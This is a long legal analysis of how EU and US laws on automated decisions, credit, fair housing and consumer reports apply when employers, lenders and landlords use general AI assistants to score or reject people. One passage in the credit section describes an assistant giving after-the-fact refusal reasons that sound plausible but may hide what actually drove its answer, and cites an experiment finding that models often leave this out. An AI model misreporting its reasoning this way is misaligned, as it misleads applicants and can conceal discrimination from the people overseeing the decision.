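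A provider that wants to rely on refusals should measure them and put the results in its technical documentation, which counts under the Act's definition of intended purpose. It might send the assistant 500 requests to score, rank or reject applicants, worded directly and indirectly, and 500 permitted requests, such as reformatting a CV or helping a candidate rewrite one. If the assistant declined 480 of the first group and 10 of the second, the provider would have good evidence of a real limit on what the assistant does. If it declined "rank these people" but answered "which of these would you call first?", that would be evidence against such a limit. In either case, refusals cannot replace the written exclusion, because the Act defines intended purpose by the information the provider supplies.

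### Social housing, credit scores and private tenants

Under point 5(a) of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for social housing, rank applicants by urgency, or match them to particular homes. Annex III has no entry for choosing private tenants.

Point 5(b) covers credit scoring for private housing. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet obligations to pay for a service or repay credit. A credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A system that produces such scores to determine access to essential services is high-risk, and the Commission's examples of these services include housing, electricity and telecommunications. The system is high-risk even if a different organisation uses the score, such as when a credit agency calculates it and a landlord makes the decision.

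A landlord who asks an assistant to rate how reliably each applicant would pay the rent is therefore probably using it for a listed purpose. The rating describes the applicant's ability and willingness to pay, even if the landlord doesn't call it a credit score. But asking which payslips look forged falls under the exception for detecting financial fraud, which covers altered income statements, provided that detecting fraud is the system's main purpose.

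Selecting tenants on other grounds is not covered. A landlord might ask which applicant seems quietest, has the warmest references from earlier landlords, or would get on with the neighbours. None of this concerns ability or willingness to pay, and the Act's list of high-risk purposes is exhaustive, so a system for these purposes would not be high-risk if the applicants were seeking an ordinary private flat. It is odd that only the assessment of payment is high-risk, since income and payment history are relevant to any tenancy, while asking "who would fit in here" invites discrimination. Discrimination law and the GDPR still apply to both kinds of assessment.

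Most landlords would ask an assistant to pick the best tenant. If the applications include incomes and employment details, the assistant will almost certainly consider ability to pay, so the request mixes a listed purpose with unlisted ones. The Commission treats a credit-scoring system as high-risk if its provider intends it for both essential and non-essential services, and by the same logic a tenant-selection tool that considers income should be high-risk too. The Commission has not given an example that settles this.

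### When the rules will apply

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one of the reasons. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

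If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A general assistant is unlikely to stay exempt for long if its provider keeps replacing the underlying model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The guidelines are also late. According to the DLA Piper analysis, the draft was originally due by 2 February 2026. It came out in May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which Article 25 covers. These should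 clarify when someone who uses a general assistant for hiring becomes its provider.

Neither document appears to be out yet. Under official developments, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported only a related draft on 24 November, a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out. The template is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Paragraph 12 could still change before the Commission adopts the final text. A provider that wants to exclude hiring, credit and benefits decisions has about a year to make its marketing, documentation and product consistent. An employer that already lets an assistant reject applicants has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now.

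## American state laws on significant decisions

The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions, so several states have written their own rules. Employment rules have applied in California since October 2025 and in Illinois since January 2026. Broader rules in California and Colorado start to apply on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's high-risk rules. The four sets of state rules differ most in how much of the judgement a machine must take over for them to apply. California's broader rules, which are privacy regulations, cover only decisions in which no person plays a real part, while the other three can apply even if a manager reads every CV.

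### California's privacy regulations

California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the threshold for these regulations relatively high. They apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must analyse the output and have the authority to change the result, so just clicking "approve" is not enough. The threshold is therefore closer to "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR than to New York City's test of how much weight a tool carries.

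A significant decision provides or denies a job, housing, a financial or lending service, education or health care. The regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The dental practice with twelve applicants is almost certainly too small to be covered, as are most private landlords.

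Before using the technology, a business must tell people what information affects the output, how it will use that output, what role a person plays in the decision and how it would decide if they opted out. It must let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. People can also ask how the system processed their information and what output it gave.

Employers don't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if they use the technology solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Given Castleman and Shen's findings, an employer can't assume that a general assistant works, and would need evidence about its own prompt and kind of job.

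The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general enforce these regulations. Rejected applicants cannot sue over them.

### Employment discrimination rules in California and Illinois

California's other rules are part of its discrimination law. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes them as clarifying how existing law applies to automated systems. Their threshold is much lower, because they cover an employer that uses AI, algorithms, statistics or other data processing to "facilitate human decision-making" about recruitment, hiring or promotion, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. They can therefore apply even when a manager gives an automated score little weight.

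The consequences are also milder. An employer may score applicants without offering an opt-out, as long as the scoring does not discriminate, directly or through disparate impact. The employer must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). A manager who scores CVs in a personal account and then deletes the conversation has probably put her employer in breach of the record-keeping rule, even if the scores were fair.

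The rules apply to employers with five or more employees, at least one of them in California. According to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, part-time and seasonal workers count towards the five.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in a similar way. An employer there violates civil rights if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or if it uses ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The second prohibition matters when someone pastes CVs into an assistant, because CVs often include home addresses. In a segregated city, an ordinary request to prefer applicants with short commutes could lead the assistant to sort them by race.

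Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI for employment purposes. The Washington Legal Foundation points out that the Act's definition of AI includes generative AI, so it almost certainly covers a chat assistant. The Act leaves how and when to give the notice to state rules, but Illinois had not adopted any by June 2026, when it postponed the process. The Act refers to notifying employees but also covers recruitment, so a cautious employer would notify applicants too. It applies to almost every employer, since having one employee in Illinois for at least 20 weeks of the year is generally enough.

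In both states, applicants can complain to the civil rights agency and eventually sue. Connecticut will add a notice requirement on 1 October 2027 for tools whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Much of the requirement comes from New York City's Local Law 144, but Connecticut does not require an audit.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, postponed it in 2025 to 30 June 2026, and then replaced it before it applied. The old law required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which concentrates on notices, explanations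 and individual rights and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law, but the state has kept the date.

Colorado's new law applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Suppose a manager gives an assistant's ranking 20% of the weight and her own reading of the CV 50%. New York City's law would probably not apply, because the ranking isn't the criterion with the most weight, but Colorado's would apply if the ranking changed who got an interview.

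Consequential decisions concern jobs, education, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. The law therefore covers a landlord who asks an AI assistant which applicant would make the quietest tenant, although the EU AI Act's list does not include this use. The law has no exemption for small organisations.

Proving that a score changed someone's mind is hard, so the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that presume influence in some cases. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, an employer whose recruiter saw the score has to show that it did not shape the decision. Relevant evidence includes what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree.

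Business groups opposed an earlier version, which also required the output to be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer who independently reached the same correct decision as the machine would trigger the presumption. The objection is fair, but someone has to bear the burden of proof, and only the employer can record how its recruiters reach decisions.

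Two exclusions matter for general assistants. The first is for tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review, so the law probably doesn't cover an assistant that only puts degrees and dates in a table. The second is for chat technology that gives consumers information or recommendations, provided that nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits such use.

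CCIA, a tech industry group, worried in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that a customer could remove this second exclusion by using an assistant for such decisions on its own initiative. The wording supports that reading, since it refers to what "a person" intends, without limiting this to the provider. The result is also sensible when applied to the manager, who could otherwise escape her duties by breaking the provider's terms.

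The provider's duty is narrower than CCIA suggests, because another section of the law requires a developer to supply documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence such decisions. A provider that says nothing about hiring therefore doesn't have to give an employer any documents in Colorado, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, saying nothing could make its assistant high-risk.

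A deployer must give notice before using the tool, and can do so with a prominent public posting. If the result is a refusal or materially worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can have factual errors corrected, but not the score itself, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

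Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so one improvised chat with an assistant is unlikely to lead to enforcement.

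| | California privacy rules | California employment rules | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Facilitates human decision-making | Employer uses AI for an employment purpose | Materially influences a decision |
| Decisions | Jobs, housing, finance, education, health care | Jobs | Jobs | As in California's privacy rules, plus insurance and essential public services |
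| Main duties | Notice, opt-out or appeal, access | No discrimination, records for four years | No discriminatory effect, notice | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
| Smallest employer | About $28 million in revenue, or extensive data use | Five employees | One employee for 20 weeks a year | No minimum |
| Enforcement | Privacy agency and attorney general | Civil rights agency and private lawsuits | Civil rights agency and private lawsuits | Attorney general only |

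### One cut-off under four sets of rules

Suppose an employer with $40 million in revenue recruits in all three states in early 2027. It asks a general assistant to score forty applicants from 0 to 100, interviews the nine who scored at least 70, and rejects the other thirty-one without reading their CVs.

California's privacy regulations apply to the thirty-one rejections because nobody considered those applicants. The employer must have given notice and must offer an opt-out or an appeal, unless it can show that the scores measure ability to do the job and do not discriminate. The regulations would not apply if someone with authority to change the result had properly reviewed all forty applications.

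That review would make little difference under the employment rules. The employer would still have to keep the scores for four years in California and give notice in Illinois. It would also be liable in both states if the cut-off unlawfully excluded, say, older applicants.

In Colorado, the score materially influenced the decision because it settled who got an interview. The October draft allowed employers to rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied hard cut-off. That defence makes sense for a fixed fact, such as whether an applicant for a nursing job has a licence. It doesn't suit this case, though its wording seems to cover it, because the employer chose the number 70 and the assistant supplied the judgement, so the score still determines who gets an interview through the cut-off. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment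 Decisions* similarly read the August draft to mean that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

The employer therefore owes the thirty-one applicants an explanation. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of an employer telling a candidate that an automated score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. Here, a truthful explanation would be that an AI assistant scored the application 61 and the employer rejected everyone below 70 without reading further. The employer could hardly call human review commercially unreasonable, because it would only require someone to read a CV.

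Applicants who got an interview and then failed it are a harder case. A score of 85 helped them get the interview, so the machine did not obviously cause the refusal. But interviewers who saw the scores might have preferred a 93 to an 85. The employer can avoid much of this difficulty by not showing interviewers the scores.

### Mobley v. Workday

All four sets of rules put most of the burden on the employer. A federal lawsuit in California tests whether applicants can also hold the software company responsible. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. He alleges that the company's recommendation system disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability.

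Workday did not employ Mobley or consider employing him, so he needed another legal basis for holding it liable. He relied on three federal discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, an approach that *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) examines. In July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court allowed the agent claim because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

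On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reported that the group may include millions of applicants. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants only against intentional discrimination, not disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017. If Workday wins this point, the largest part of the case could end without a ruling on whether its software is fair.

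The court ruled again in June 2026, this time on Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs outside the state. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported that the judge let the out-of-state claims continue because of conduct at Workday's California headquarters. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. As of late 2026, the agent theory has survived motions to dismiss, but no court has found that Workday was an agent or that its tools discriminated.

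### Whether the theory could reach a general assistant

The employer in the cut-off example delegated the rejection of thirty-one people as completely as any Workday customer does. The 2024 ruling also distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision. A general assistant told only to "score these out of 100" chooses its own criteria, so in this respect it may look more like an agent than conventional screening software does.

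The main obstacle is the relationship between the AI company and the employer. An agent ordinarily agrees to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control. Workday contracted with employers to handle their applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic supply a general service and don't know a particular vacancy exists. If the manager uses a personal account, they have no contract with her employer. As under the EU AI Act, their terms and marketing could strengthen or weaken their position.

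A large lawsuit over chat assistants would also be harder to organise because each manager writes her own prompt, whereas the applicants suing Workday can point to a common recommendation system.

The theory more plausibly applies to a company that builds a CV-screening product on someone else's language model, since that company sells the screening itself. Colorado makes a similar distinction for its own discrimination law. Under the new statute, a developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Courts divide responsibility according to relative fault, and a party generally can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. These rules protect providers only against claims under Colorado law.

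The June ruling also matters to providers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so if a court treated either company as an agent, California law might apply even when an Ohio employer rejected an Ohio applicant.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has so far declined to override these rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes the order as a complication for businesses, but only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law can override that law. The executive order would therefore not be a defence for an employer that stopped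 giving the notice Illinois requires. The April 2026 court order against Colorado concerned a law that the state has since replaced.

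## Credit and housing

American lending law has distinguished formulas from human judgement since the 1970s, and it gives lenders more freedom to consider age when they use a formula. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under these rules, lenders may use some scoring formulas that give a young applicant fewer points for her age, but a loan officer judging the same application may not hold her age against her directly.

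### Two ways of judging a borrower

The formulas with this freedom must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". In testimony to Congress, the Federal Reserve (2010) shortened this to "validated system". The CFPB definition has four criteria:

1. The system rests on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts.
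3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it so that it keeps predicting well.

Regulation B calls every other way of evaluating applicants a "judgmental system". The classification therefore depends on whether the method has been validated, not on whether a person or a machine applies it. A clerk who adds up points on a validated paper scorecard is not using a judgmental system, but a computer program whose owner made up the weights is one.

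A validated system may use age to predict repayment, presumably because the effect of age can be measured from data, while a loan officer can only guess at it. But the system must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as any younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 25 and 25 points to those aged 25 to 61, it must give at least 25 to those aged 62 or over.

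Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender using a judgmental system may consider age only to assess a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". For example, it may not reject someone for being 60, but it may ask whether her retirement income will support the loan until the end of its term. It may also consider that a young applicant with a short employment history has only just started work. A lender using either kind of system may favour an applicant because she is 62 or older.

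### Where a language model's opinion belongs

Suppose a loan officer at a small lender pastes a 67-year-old's application for a $12,000 car loan into a general assistant and asks whether to approve it. The assistant answers "62 out of 100, decline". This answer resembles a credit score but meets none of the four criteria. The model learned mainly from text, not from a comparison of good and bad borrowers. Its provider developed it for general use. Nobody has validated its loan assessments against actual repayments, and the provider may replace the model before anyone could revalidate them.

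The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, classifies credit systems that do not meet the criteria as judgmental systems. The commentary does not mention language models, but an assistant's score that fails even one criterion would almost certainly fall into this category, along with a loan officer's personal judgment.

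The lender must therefore ensure that the assistant does not count the applicant's age against her, which is difficult if her date of birth is in the application. Regulation B also forbids some generalisations about groups that language models readily produce. A lender may not use statistics about which women are likely to have children, and it must assess the reliability of part-time pay, alimony or a pension from the applicant's own circumstances. If the assistant marks the applicant down because "part-time income tends to be unstable", it is judging her by what is typical of a group. The loan officer can delete the date of birth and marital status before pasting in the application, but not the part-time income, because the officer needs to know the amount.

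The lender could try to turn the assistant into a validated system by fixing a prompt, having the assistant score 5,000 past applications, and checking the scores against who repaid. That would partly meet the third and fourth criteria, but not the first, which requires that the way applications are weighed come from data on borrowers. A more promising method is to have the assistant only extract facts, such as monthly debts and time in the current job, and then fit a statistical model that predicts repayment from them. This model could qualify as a validated system, but a lender that makes sixty loans a year has too little data to build one. It may use a system built on several lenders' data, but must validate it on its own borrowers when it has enough of them.

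### Reasons the lender actually used

A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, whether a person or a formula made the decision. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days to do so after it receives a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough, so "The AI scored you 62" would be an invalid reason. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may notify applicants orally.

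Congress wanted applicants to benefit from learning why they were denied credit. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt as example reasons. Someone who learns that her debts were the problem can pay some off and reapply.

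The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The Court of Justice requires more of European lenders that automate their decisions, but the American duty also covers refusals made without automation.

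In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If the loan officer follows the assistant's "decline" without reading the application, she hasn't reviewed any factors. The lender might argue that it reviewed the application itself by using the assistant, since Regulation B's definition of a person includes companies. But the lender still wouldn't know which factors led the assistant to its answer.

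The easiest mistake is to ask for the reasons after the decision. Suppose the assistant answers "decline" and the loan officer refuses the loan. A few days later, she asks the assistant to write the notice, and it lists high debt and a short time in the current job as the reasons. Both are in the application and are common reasons for refusing a loan. But the assistant may have listed them because they sound plausible in such a notice, while its original answer depended on the applicant's address or disability benefits. The experiment with hidden hints described earlier found that models often leave out what changed their answer. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debts and be refused again for the original reason. If that reason was the disability benefits, the false notice would also have concealed discrimination.

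The loan officer can avoid this by reading the application, writing down her own reasons before she decides, and asking the assistant only to phrase them. Lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, so her notes would also be available if the applicant complained.

Some lenders combine both kinds of system. For example, a lender might use a validated scorecard to approve the best applicants and refuse the worst, then have an assistant assess the borderline group from bank statements. The reasons the lender gives for refusing a borderline applicant must come from both stages, while the reasons for a refusal based on the scorecard alone must come only from the scorecard.

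A lender can also trigger the duty without noticing, particularly if an assistant on its website answers customers' questions. Whether an exchange counts as an application depends on how the lender responds rather than on what the customer asked. If the assistant only explains the usual interest rates, it is replying to an inquiry. But if it evaluates what a customer has told it and replies that the lender would not approve her because of her bankruptcy, the lender has refused an application and owes her a notice.

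### The withdrawn circulars and the end of the effects test

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had given lenders more explicit warnings about algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough if the box does not reflect the real reason.

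The withdrawn circulars interpreted wording in Regulation B and its commentary that is still in force. Lenders must therefore still give specific reasons that describe the factors they actually used. A lender that sends an invented reason still breaks the rule, although the agency is probably less likely to pursue it now.

A more substantial change took effect on 21 July 2026, when a final rule removed the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

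This leaves a gap for general assistants. Suppose an assistant gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, and most of the people it marks down are Black. The lender never mentioned postcodes, and the assistant's provider never thought about the lender's loans, so it would be very hard to show that anyone intended to use postcodes as a proxy for race. If the assistant instead gave a lower score to the same application when only the name changed, that would be disparate treatment, which the commentary still regards as illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate. A lender can test for this by swapping names.

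The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the Act. If a court rejected that reading, a lender that had followed the official interpretation in good faith would have a defence against civil liability. That defence would not apply under state discrimination law or the federal Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans.

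### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a newer right that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages.

Under Article 18 of the directive, a borrower can obtain human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. She can ask the lender to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also express her point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right. If it refuses the loan, it must also tell her that the assessment used automated processing.

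The directive's word "involves" sets a much lower threshold than "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a loan officer in Lyon reads an application closely, asks an assistant to rate the applicant's ability to repay, gives the rating little weight and refuses the loan. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even on the Court of Justice's broad reading in the SCHUFA case. The directive applies because the assessment involved automated processing, but it doesn't forbid the automated assessment, and the applicant gets a review only if she asks for one.

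The directive also limits what data the lender may give the assistant. A creditworthiness assessment may not use special category data, such as health information, or data from social networks. A lender therefore breaks these rules if it has an assistant search an applicant's social media posts for signs of reckless spending, even if a person carefully reviews the result.

A directive takes effect through national law, so borrowers rely on their own country's version of these rules. Governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt one, and France did so by ordinance in September 2025. If a country is late, borrowers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender, but they still have their rights under the GDPR. In December 2027, the EU AI Act will add its duties for systems that assess creditworthiness.

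### Choosing a tenant

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status. The ban on familial-status discrimination mainly protects families with children. A landlord might ask an assistant which applicant would be quietest, and it might rank a couple first because they have no children. If she follows that ranking, she discriminates unlawfully, even though she never mentioned children.

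Some small landlords are largely exempt, such as an owner who lives in a building with no more than four homes. The exemption doesn't cover advertising, so such an owner could not lawfully publish an assistant-written advertisement with the words "no children".

In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued guidance that applied this to tenant screening and treated both landlords and screening companies as responsible for discriminatory results. HUD advised them to consider only information relevant to whether someone would be a good tenant, to disregard unreliable records, and to let applicants dispute errors. It withdrew the guidance in September 2025, and in January 2026 it proposed to delete its regulation on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, because neither step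 can overturn the Supreme Court's decision, but they can expect less help from HUD.

The best-known lawsuit of this kind concerned SafeRent, a company that scored rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. She had paid her rent on time for more than sixteen years, but the management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score and told her it could not override the result. She and others sued in 2022. They alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying heavily on credit history and ignoring the vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court allowed the main housing claims to proceed.

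SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers, or recommend whether to accept them, unless independent fair housing experts have validated the score. It may still supply the underlying records, so in effect it goes back to giving facts and leaves the assessment to the landlord. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

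A general assistant could easily make the mistake that the plaintiffs alleged. Many American landlords require an income of three times the rent. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month, and an applicant with a monthly income of $1,900 has a voucher that reduces her share to $570. She passes if the assistant applies the rule to her share, which requires an income of $1,710, but fails if it applies the rule to the full rent, which requires $6,000. A landlord who asks only for "the most reliable payer" may never learn which calculation the assistant made.

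### When a file becomes a consumer report

Landlords, lenders and employers have further duties if they rely on a "consumer report". The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law, defines this term by the content of the information, its purpose and the organisation that supplies it.

The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, which covers almost anything a landlord would want to know. Someone must have used or collected it, or expect to use it, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other transactions, including renting a home. It must also come from a consumer reporting agency, an organisation that, for a fee or on a cooperative non-profit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to provide such reports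 to others.

The definition of a consumer report doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine compiled the file. If a file is a consumer report, the agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy and must investigate when the person it describes disputes an entry. A landlord's adverse action notice must name the agency. An employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining the report and give her a copy before rejecting her.

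A lawsuit against Eightfold AI tests how broadly the definition applies. Eightfold sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers include Microsoft and PayPal, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) attributes the scoring to a proprietary large language model. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled files on applicants and scored each one's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026)). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the data allegedly included social media profiles, location data and online activity, and that the software labelled people with terms like "team player" or "introvert".

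In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information provided by applicants (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The two sides therefore disagree about both the law and where the information came from. Eightfold would look like a toolmaker if it only scored submitted CVs, but much more like a company that compiles files on people if it added data scraped from elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October.

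Earlier decisions give Eightfold some support. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, did not become a consumer reporting agency just by licensing software that lenders used to evaluate borrowers. The court reasoned that the lenders did the evaluating. That decision binds the court hearing the Eightfold case. The applicants have also lost the support of a 2024 CFPB circular that treated third-party files and algorithmic scores for hiring as potential consumer reports. The agency withdrew it along with the circulars on lending.

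### An assistant that looks up a would-be tenant

Suppose a landlord gives an assistant an applicant's name and city and asks it to search the web and say whether the applicant would be a good tenant. The assistant finds a court listing for an eviction, some photographs of parties and an angry review of a former landlord, and combines them in a one-page profile.

The profile meets the first two parts of the definition because it bears on the applicant's reputation and mode of living, and the landlord has said she will use it to choose a tenant. It is harder to determine whether the assistant's provider is a consumer reporting agency. The provider may charge a subscription, and its product has just assembled information about a consumer. But the provider offers a general tool, and it probably doesn't assemble information for the purpose of supplying consumer reports.

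A decision about LinkedIn supports the same conclusion. LinkedIn let paying users find a job applicant's former colleagues to ask for references. The court for the Northern District of California held in *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015) that the search results were not consumer reports, partly because LinkedIn had collected its members' job histories to help them share that information. The provider of a general assistant has a weaker argument in one respect, because the would-be tenant never gave it her details to share. The assistant also differs from Fannie Mae's software because it finds information that the landlord did not have.

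A provider's marketing could affect whether it counts as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had sold profiles for use in hiring without following the FCRA. Spokeo's terms told users that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the Commission considered this disclaimer insufficient because Spokeo had promoted the profiles to recruiters. An AI company that advertised its assistant for vetting tenants could not safely rely on a disclaimer either.

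| Who compiles the information | Is it probably a consumer report? |
|---|---|
| The landlord searches the web herself | No, because nobody supplies a report to her |
| The landlord pastes the rental application into an assistant for an opinion | No, because the assistant only analyses what the applicant provided |
| A general assistant searches the web for the landlord | Probably not, unless its provider promotes it for such checks |
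| A company sells a tenant-checking service that uses a language model to search the web | Yes |
| A letting agent compiles profiles with an assistant and regularly sells them to landlords | Yes, and the agent is the reporting agency |

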